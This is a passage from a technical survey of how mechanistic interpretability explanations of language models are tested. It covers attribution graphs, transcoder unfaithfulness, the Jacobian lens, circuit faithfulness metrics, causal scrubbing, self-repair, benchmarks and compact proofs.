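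No graph explains where the error corrections come from, because they appear as nodes with no inputs. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they show what information moved between words but not why the model attended to those words. In one example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph traces the three letters back to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". "National" has almost no influence in the graph, probably because it mainly affects where the model attends.

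### Testing a traced explanation on Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model is prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas and outputs "Austin". In the attribution graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

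The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original. They suppressed the Texas features in Haiku and activated features for California without changing the prompt. The answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, we would not expect adding California to produce California's capital. The experiment supports the claim that Haiku works out the state on the way to the answer. It does not show that the graph contains every step, or how much the direct path contributes in a normal run.

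The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts. Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work.

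### The right outputs by the wrong mechanism

A replacement model may also reach the same outputs in a different way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, shows how this can happen in a network that computes absolute values. For each input number, the network adds two neurons:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns this solution almost exactly. Olah then repeated one input in the training data, with a 1 in each of the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The correct mechanism uses three active features for this input, and training penalises active features. When the repeated input made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a single feature that detects the whole pattern and produces the whole answer. The original network has no such feature and processes each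 position separately.

A simplified version with three inputs of 0 or 1 shows how the two can come apart. For these inputs, the network's output equals its input. Suppose the transcoder's special feature is

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2),$$

which it adds to all three outputs. Each position also has its own feature, which equals its input minus half the sum of the other two, or 0 if that is negative.

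| Input | Network | Special feature | Separate features | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The transcoder gives the correct output on the repeated input and whenever only one position is active. If most training data consists of such inputs, its average error will be low. But its explanation of the repeated input is still wrong, because it implies that the first output depends on all three inputs.

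Olah proposes a remedy based on this difference. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original network, each output responds only to its own input, but near the repeated input, the special feature makes each output respond to all three inputs. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, the special feature disappeared. Olah stresses that the results are preliminary and expects a perfect match to be undesirable in real models, because features that share neurons blur the Jacobian.

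Cross-layer transcoders can fail in an additional way, according to *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong report from a one-week research sprint. The report describes a hand-built network that takes four true-or-false inputs and checks whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. The first layer tests each pair, and the second layer combines the results.

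The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, yet none of its second-layer features was active. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. An ordinary transcoder, trained separately for each layer, found the correct two steps.

An intervention shows the difference. Suppose $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, so the answer is "true". Deleting the first layer's result for $a$ and $b$ makes the original network's second layer output "false". The lookup table doesn't use that result, so it predicts that the output will stay "true".

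The usual training penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined together. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length 2, so the penalty is only twice the penalty for writing to one layer. Activating a separate feature in each layer would make it four times the one-layer penalty. The report suggests penalizing each layer separately, but a commenter who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers.

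Real models show signs of the same bias. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. The two types also gave different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B continues the text of the MIT software licence with "sell". In the ordinary transcoders, general features for lists of present-tense verbs worked together with features that promote forms of "sell". With the cross-layer transcoder, the model appeared to have memorised the passage and to be looking up the next word.

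Suppressing the verb-list features in the original model changed "sell" to "selling", and the same intervention had a similar effect on an invented licence. This is evidence that the model has such features and that they affect its output here. The researchers accept that the cross-layer account could still be right for this passage, because nobody knows the true circuit. Anthropic's graphs of Haiku used cross-layer transcoders, so they may also leave out intermediate steps. The Dallas experiment is more trustworthy than the graph alone because the swap took place in Haiku itself.

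### The Jacobian lens

All these methods are designed to reproduce as much of the activations or MLP outputs as possible. This makes sense if the parts with the most variance are also the most important, but they may not be. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with a standard deviation of 1, and the later layers use only the smaller one. A reconstruction that keeps only the larger coordinate explains 99% of the variance but loses all the information that affects the output.

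*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, suggests that something similar happens in real models. It introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for finding directions that tend to make a model produce a particular word, immediately or later in the text. Anthropic's neuron researchers later used the lens to interpret what neurons contribute to the output.

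To build it, the researchers take the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ and calculate how a tiny change there would affect the final layer at the same position and later ones. They average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits gives one direction for each vocabulary token. The lens then ranks the tokens by how strongly the current activation points along their directions.

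On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 70% of such swaps on 50 questions of this type, the model gave the answer that fits the new concept.

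Typically, only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. "J-space" is the paper's term for the set of activations that such small combinations can form. The J-space part of the model's activations never accounted for more than 10% of their variance.

### How much the small part matters

To compare this part with the rest, the researchers found a direction for each unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They split each direction into a J-space part, which held roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, but only 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed. Most of the remainder's effect therefore seems to depend on later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

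In a similar comparison, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it. The J-space part brought the new item into the five most likely answers on 59% of trials, while the remainder did so on 5%. Here the researchers scaled both parts to the same size, so a stronger push does not explain the difference. This result is less surprising than the other one, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words.

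To find out which abilities depend on the J-space, researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position across a range of layers. They kept directions for words the model was already likely to say next, to avoid simply deleting its answer. In the most severe version, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero.

| Little or no loss | Large loss |
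|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Questions with an unspoken intermediate step |
| Finding an answer in a given text | Recalling trivia without answer options |
| Classifying sentiment | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translating and summarising |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets |

On the tasks in the right-hand column, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. School mathematics problems fell in between. Sonnet 4.5 did far better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, perhaps because the text then contained the intermediate results.

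A model can need a piece of information for one task but not for another. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the J-lens directions for Spanish and French. The model said French when asked to name the language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

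Variance explained is therefore a poor measure of importance for some tasks. An SAE could in principle reconstruct 90% of the variance, miss the J-space entirely and leave a model that can no longer reason through an unspoken step. Loss recovered might not reveal the problem either. Removing the J-space directions affected most next-token predictions on ordinary text much less than answers to the reasoning questions, and an average over all tokens would hide the few large failures. But fluent writing, classification and reading all seem to rely on the 90% of the variance outside the J-space.

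### Nanda's review and replication

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, to review the work publicly. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. Nanda is less sure of the more detailed claims about this memory's properties, and takes no strong position on the comparison with the "global workspace", a theory of conscious access in the human brain.

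Nanda and two colleagues also built a lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts. Swaps had only a weak effect on what the model reported thinking of. Tests with intermediate concepts in another language worked, but tests on planning rhymes and on arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks these failures could be due to mistakes in the replication or to the model being less capable.

For facts that need two steps, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. One possible explanation is that the directions for France and Paris are closely related, so exchanging France for China changes the capital without any second step of reasoning. Anthropic had checked for this in its own models and found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer. Nanda finds that check convincing and suspects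 that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to show the difference.

The experiments Nanda lists do not include removing the J-space or comparing it with the remainder, so the evidence that such a small share of the variance matters so much still comes from Anthropic's models. The size of that share is also uncertain, because the lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Nanda expects it to miss some concepts and produce false positives. If a model's working memory also holds concepts that take several tokens to name, working memory could account for more of the variance than the J-space figure.

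## Explaining a behaviour with a few components

A dictionary of features describes everything at one point in a network, and most of those features are irrelevant to any single behaviour. Researchers can instead pick one behaviour and look for its circuit, the few components and connections that produce it. They then have to show that these components can produce the behaviour without the rest of the network, and that they do so in the way the researchers describe.

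### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) comes close to fully explaining one small transformer. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so sums wrap around after 112 and 50 + 80 gives 17. It has one layer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through those training pairs it also got nearly all the other pairs right.

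The network treats numbers as positions on a circle. For a frequency $k$, the number $n$ has the angle $w_k n$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn changes nothing, just as adding 113 changes nothing in this kind of arithmetic. The calculation has four steps:

1. The embeddings turn $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$.
2. Attention and the MLP combine them into the cosine and sine of the total angle $s = w_k(a+b)$. If $x$ is the angle of $a$ and $y$ the angle of $b$, then $\cos s = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$, and a similar formula gives $\sin s$.
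3. For each possible answer $c$, with angle $t = w_k c$, the output weights compute $\cos(s-t) = \cos s\cos t + \sin s\sin t$. For a given $c$, the terms $\cos t$ and $\sin t$ are constants, so this is just a weighted sum of the values from step 2.
4. The network adds up the results for five key frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The logit for $c$ is therefore roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

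where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each frequency.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Here that requires $k(a+b-c)$ to be a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and does not divide $k$, it must divide $a+b-c$, which makes $c$ the right answer. All five cosines therefore reach 1 at the right answer and at no other value of $c$.

A single frequency would pick the right answer in exact arithmetic, but only just. With $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 gives 14 × 8 = 112, almost a full turn of 113, and its cosine is 0.998. Other frequencies have their near misses in other places, so the sum has a much clearer peak. For 50 + 80, with equal weights of 1, some of the values are:

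| Possible answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 33 does, so the right answer leads by 2.41 with five frequencies, compared with less than 0.002 with one.

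Nanda and colleagues tested this account by writing the network's logits as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$ and removing some of the waves. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not. When they kept only the 40 of 12,769 wave components that belong to the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. They also restricted the MLP's activations to the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines in step 2, which halved the loss. Removing only those ten directions raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

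The weighted sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits. When it replaced the real logits, the average loss on the roughly 9,000 untrained pairs was about 0.00000005. A single wrong answer would have raised that average above 0.00007, so the formula and the network must choose the same answer for every pair. The formula predicts exact probabilities less well. Its loss is lower than the network's own 0.00000024 because the network's logits also include small terms that the formula omits, and these slightly raise the loss.

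Repeating these tests at different stages of training showed when the mechanism had formed. By about 1,400 passes the network had memorised its training pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes it still failed on new pairs, but the loss measured with only the key frequencies kept began to fall. Performance on new pairs jumped only after that, as training removed the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would happen. Networks can also learn a different algorithm for the same task, as *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) mentions, so each new network has to be checked separately.

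### How GPT-2 picks the right name

Language models do many things at once, and explanations of their behaviour are less complete. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm for this task finds the names, drops the one that appears twice and outputs the other.

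Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. In GPT-2 small, the difference averages 3.56, and the right name gets the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences. To find the components responsible, they used path patching. It replaces a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along chosen routes, such as directly to the logits. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those, and so on back to the input.

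The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups:

| Group | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | Connect the second "John" to the first and pass on the first one's position |
| Induction heads | Find the same position by a different route, using the previous-token heads |
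| S-inhibition heads | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name when the ordinary name movers are missing |

Separate experiments support some of these roles. When a name mover attends fully to a name, that name is among the five tokens the head promotes most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. There is less evidence for other roles, and Wang and colleagues did not have time for some checks of the duplicate-token and induction heads. They also left the MLPs in place throughout. GPT-2 small cannot do the task when all MLPs after the first layer are removed, so the 26 heads are only part of the mechanism.

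### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit on its own by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that have the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. They then applied three tests.

**Faithfulness** compares the circuit with the whole model. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance.

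**Completeness** asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms, and either is enough for the right answer. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful. But if the experimenter removes that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails and the model still works. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the model, $C$ the circuit and $K$ a set of heads in the circuit, completeness requires

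$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

to be small for every $K$. There are too many sets to try them all. For random sets and for whole groups of heads the gap was small, but a search for the worst set found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them.

**Minimality** means that every head in the circuit is needed. A head passes the test if removing it changes the logit difference when some other set of heads is already missing. All 26 heads passed, although for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

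A cruder circuit, without the backup and negative name movers and with fewer heads in some other groups, was about as faithful as the full one. It did much worse on completeness when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but both circuits did about equally badly when they searched for the worst set to remove. So high faithfulness does not show that a list of components is the right one. The full circuit has some use beyond the original sentences, since it helped the researchers construct sentences on which GPT-2 makes more mistakes.

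### Causal scrubbing

Keeping 26 heads and averaging out the rest tests which heads matter, but not what they do. A false explanation of what the same 26 heads do would also score 87%. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test whose result depends on the explanation. The researcher specifies which components matter, what each one represents and which inputs it depends on. A program then makes all the replacements that should be harmless if the explanation is true, many of them in the same run, and measures how well the network still performs.

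Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first is above 3, component B checks whether the second is above 3, and component D reports whether either check succeeded. On the input 5, 6, 7, the program can replace A's activation with its value on 8, 0, 4, because the first number is above 3 in both cases. It can replace B's activation with its value on 1, 9, 2, because the second number is above 3 in both cases. A fourth component, C, plays no part in the hypothesis, so its activation can come from any input. Under the hypothesis, only the first number matters to A, so the program can also replace what A receives from the second and third numbers with values from other inputs.

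If a hypothesis is correct, the network should still perform well when Redwood replaces its activations. Redwood takes the replacement values from real inputs because, unlike zeros or averages, they keep an activation's typical properties and break only its connection to the current answer. Interchange interventions can also test whether the output changes in the predicted way.

Redwood applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. Redwood hypothesised that two heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing brackets, and that a third checks whether a bracket ever closes before it opens. On a scale where 100% is the original loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels, the score was 88% when the hypothesis included a detailed claim about how the first two heads work, 84% when it included one about the third,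 and 72% when it included both. More specific hypotheses permit more replacements, so their errors have more chances to lower the score.

The second case was induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. After "A B … A", they make "B" more likely. The simplest textbook account recovered only 35% of performance in a two-layer model. Redwood raised this to 86% by adding several details, for example that the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

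These percentages are hard to interpret. In a comment a few months later, one of Redwood's researchers admitted being confused about what they mean, because a score well below 100% could come from a mostly correct account with small gaps or from a badly wrong one. A high score does not prove that a hypothesis is correct either. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which of them a component detects. A hypothesis can also score higher by leaving out components that suppress the behaviour, such as the negative name movers.

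In a later comment, Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both projects, called the results for the indirect-object circuit "mediocre". He says the method's negative results led the team to stop working on interpretability within months, and he doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Another commenter reports that the explanation of modular addition held up quite well under the same kind of test.

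### Scores that change with the method of ablation

The 87% figure for the indirect-object circuit also depends on how Wang and colleagues removed the other heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit in several other ways.

| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher, with a median well over 100% when the test respects the circuit's token positions |
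| Use values from another sentence instead of averages | Lower, though clearly so only when ablating whole components |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that mention the repeated name first | Higher |

A score over 100% means the circuit separates the two names more strongly than the whole model does. This can happen when the ablated parts normally work against the right answer. The first row is the hardest to reconcile with the original result, because its version of the test best fits the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who describe their circuit in terms of connections at particular token positions.

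The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%. Dividing for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. On the real data, averaging the scores for individual sentences also gave much higher results. Those scores varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model's average much better than it predicts the logit difference on a given sentence.

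Miller and colleagues show one source of the problem in a tiny transformer that they compiled from a known program, so its mechanism is known. At each position, the transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection gives an attention head information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing this information with the value from another input changes nothing, which makes the connection seem irrelevant, but replacing it with zeros destroys the position information, which makes the connection seem essential. The results are answers to different questions, because only the first test takes knowledge of position for granted.

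The same applies to GPT-2. Averages over sentences with three names preserve whatever information leads the model to predict that a name comes next. The 87% figure therefore supports the claim that the 26 heads are mostly responsible for choosing between the names when the rest of the model still supplies that information. It does not show that they could complete the sentence if the other heads contributed nothing. Miller and colleagues recommend choosing an ablation that suits the claim and reporting it precisely.

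Scores can be far from 100% in other circuits too. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) used features to build circuits for temporarily ambiguous sentences. One circuit had 348% of the full model's logit difference, and another had 7%. Adding more features moved the scores towards 100%, but not steadily. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which studies how irrelevant reference values sway models, checks that its score tracks this behaviour before using it to look for a circuit.

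### When later layers make up for the loss

Ablation can understate how much a component matters, because other components may compensate for its removal, an effect researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the heads that normally supply the answer, and expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, had increased their effect on the output and largely made up for the loss.

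Four of the eight behaved much like name movers before the ablation, and the other four did various other things. Wang and colleagues suspect, but had not tested, that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so would favour models that still work when parts are missing.

Self-repair can mislead someone who tests one head at a time. Suppose a main head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds 3 only if the main head's contribution is missing. Removing either head alone leaves the difference at 3, so the tester would conclude that neither matters, but removing both brings it down to 0. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) shows that the effect of changing one route into a component can similarly depend on another route into it.

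A small drop in performance after an ablation shows only that the model can do the task without the component. The component may still have contributed a lot in the normal run, because other components can compensate for its removal (self-repair). Path patching partly solves this problem because it can measure a head's direct contribution to the logits while other heads keep their normal values. A large drop is better evidence that a component matters, but an unusual replacement value may instead have disrupted later layers. Removing components in combination helps with self-repair, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, with 67 million possible sets for just 26 heads.

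### Circuits made of neurons

Attention heads are large components, so listing them gives little detail about a computation. Arora and colleagues looked for much finer circuits among the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They mainly tested subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is", sometimes with other nouns in between.

They estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying two quantities: how much its activation changes when the subject changes from singular to plural, and how strongly the output responds to small changes in that activation. Because exact responses are noisy in a deep network, their method, RelP, uses a simplified copy of the model for this estimate, with attention patterns and some other quantities fixed at their current values. They then ran the original model with only the highest-ranked neurons active as normal and all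 others fixed at their average activations.

About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and removing the same 200 almost eliminated the behaviour. This counts a neuron separately at each token position, so 200 is a tiny share of the total. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than SAE features, partly because they used the MLP's output instead of the neurons' own activations. Circuits built from MLP outputs had to be about 100 times larger.

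A small set of neurons can still interact in complicated ways. In a separate test, Arora and colleagues started with 1,000 neurons and ranked the connections between them. They needed about 100,000 connections to reach a little over 80% faithfulness. All these scores are averages over sentences built from four templates, so they show that the neurons control agreement in those templates, but not that they do so in other sentences.

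The team also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Anthropic had studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found 257 important neurons in Llama and hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that closely match Anthropic's, including neurons for Texas and neurons that promote the names of capitals. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activity of the group for the general idea of a state did not alter the top answer, so its role is less certain. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

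### Results on a common benchmark

Different tasks and ablations make circuit-finding methods hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, gives them the same models and tasks. A method ranks the model's connections by importance, and the benchmark keeps a growing share $k$ of them, replacing the rest with values from a contrasting input. One of its scores is the average distance from perfect faithfulness,

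$$\int_0^1 |1 - \text{faithfulness}(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit with share $k$ of the connections. Zero is perfect, and a circuit that overshoots 100% loses as much as one that falls equally far short.

Arora and colleagues report these results for Llama 3.1:

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Easy science | Hard science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
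| Random ranking | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Ranking whole components | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Ranking connections | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Ranking connections with RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The second and third methods are standard estimates based on gradients. The simpler of the two methods for connections performs as well as RelP on average. By this measure, finding the important connections is now nearly solved for the indirect-object and arithmetic tasks. Science questions are harder, perhaps because they require more varied knowledge than sentences from a template do.

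*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits and made notable gains by combining methods and by regularisation, which discourages a method from fitting quirks of its data. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* trains a separate network on examples with known circuits and uses it to predict circuits in unseen cases, to avoid starting afresh for each model and task. In preliminary results on small models, this approach was competitive with methods that analyse each case individually.

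The same kind of explanation sometimes seems to work for both smaller and larger models. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared circuits for indirect objects, repeated sequences and factual recall in six models with 160 million to 7 billion weights, all small by current standards. A model's architecture predicted the shape of its circuits more reliably than its size did.

A good benchmark score shows that a method has found the right components, but not what those components do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that explaining what components do still mostly requires human analysis. It introduces what it describes as the first benchmark for AI agents that try to explain a circuit's components and how they work together.

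### Turning an explanation into a proof

All the tests so far measure performance on a sample of inputs, usually as an average. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter test, which requires a proof that a network's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least a certain value. Running the network on every input would prove this, but for most networks that proof would be far too long. A good explanation of how the network works should make a shorter proof possible, so explanations can be judged by the length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees.

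In one study, researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The head attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in that number, so if the two largest numbers are 50 and 47, then 50 gets about 41 times as much attention as 47.

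There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. The first shortcut relies on attention computing a weighted average. The sequence 10, 25, 50, 31 is in a sense a mixture of simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, such as 10, 10, 50, 31 and 25, 25, 50, 31. Gross and colleagues prove that if one of these networks is right on all the simpler sequences, it is also right on the mixture. The proof then has to cover only combinations of three numbers instead of four. Shorter proofs also use how the head attends and copies, so they can cover two numbers at a time.

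| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantees get weaker although the networks stay the same, because a proof has to allow for the worst possible behaviour of everything it does not cover. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to their most harmful values instead of the usual average or random ones.

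The refinement in the last row shows how understanding can recover some of the loss. Suppose a researcher needs a lower bound on $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$ but can consider only two variables at a time. Adding the lowest values of the two terms gives a valid bound, but it may be too low because the terms may reach their lowest values at different $y$. If the researcher knows that $g$ depends mostly on $y$, they can add the average of $g$ for each $y$ to the first term and take a separate worst case only for the small remainder. In these networks, this step doubled the guarantee with almost no extra computation.

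Small unexplained errors remain the main obstacle, because they can add up. Suppose 100 parts of a network each contribute an unexplained error of 0.01, either positive or negative. If the signs are random, the total will typically be about 0.1, but a proof that uses no information about the signs must allow for a total of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network is almost always right, but the proof cannot guarantee it. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified three of the network's matrices separately. Each simplification was accurate, but the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee became worthless.

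Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. If so, the problem would be worse in deeper networks. Even among proofs of the same length, the guarantees were tighter for networks that fit the simple account of attention more closely, which supports using guarantees to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for judging the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, and lists later work on it by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Gross and colleagues suggest that larger models may require arguments about how unexplained errors typically combine, which is a weaker standard than a proof about the worst case.

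## Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input

A proof that a description is correct would cover every possible input, but nobody can yet write a useful one for a large network. Most other tests check a description on more inputs of the kind used to develop it, such as new sentences from the same template. If two descriptions agree on all such inputs, these tests cannot show which one is right. Testing on out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a different kind, can.

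Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give an example from translation. Spanish marks the gender of a doctor, so a model that translates from English has to choose one. Suppose every man in the training data is a doctor and every doctor is a man, and one neuron makes the model write the masculine "el". The neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest a bias, or men, which would not. Both descriptions fit every training sentence but lead to different predictions about a female doctor. Lee and colleagues therefore consider prediction the strongest form of evaluation. They want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, yet meets all three standards.

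A network's output on new inputs may also depend on parts of the network that had no effect on its output for familiar inputs. A description can omit these parts and still be correct for every familiar input.

### Simplifications that hold only on familiar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The networks had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the brackets they matched. Their accuracy was perfect when the pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training with other bracket types, almost perfect on new patterns, and about 75% on strings nested more deeply than those in training.

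An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one. In the second layer of these networks, the head attends to the most recent unclosed bracket. Researchers often study keys and queries by keeping only the few directions in which they vary most. Friedman and colleagues found those directions from 1,000 training strings, then ran the network with the rest removed. With four dimensions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but it often disagreed on new ones, where the original was still almost always right. Someone using the simplified network to predict the original's behaviour would therefore have expected failures that did not happen.

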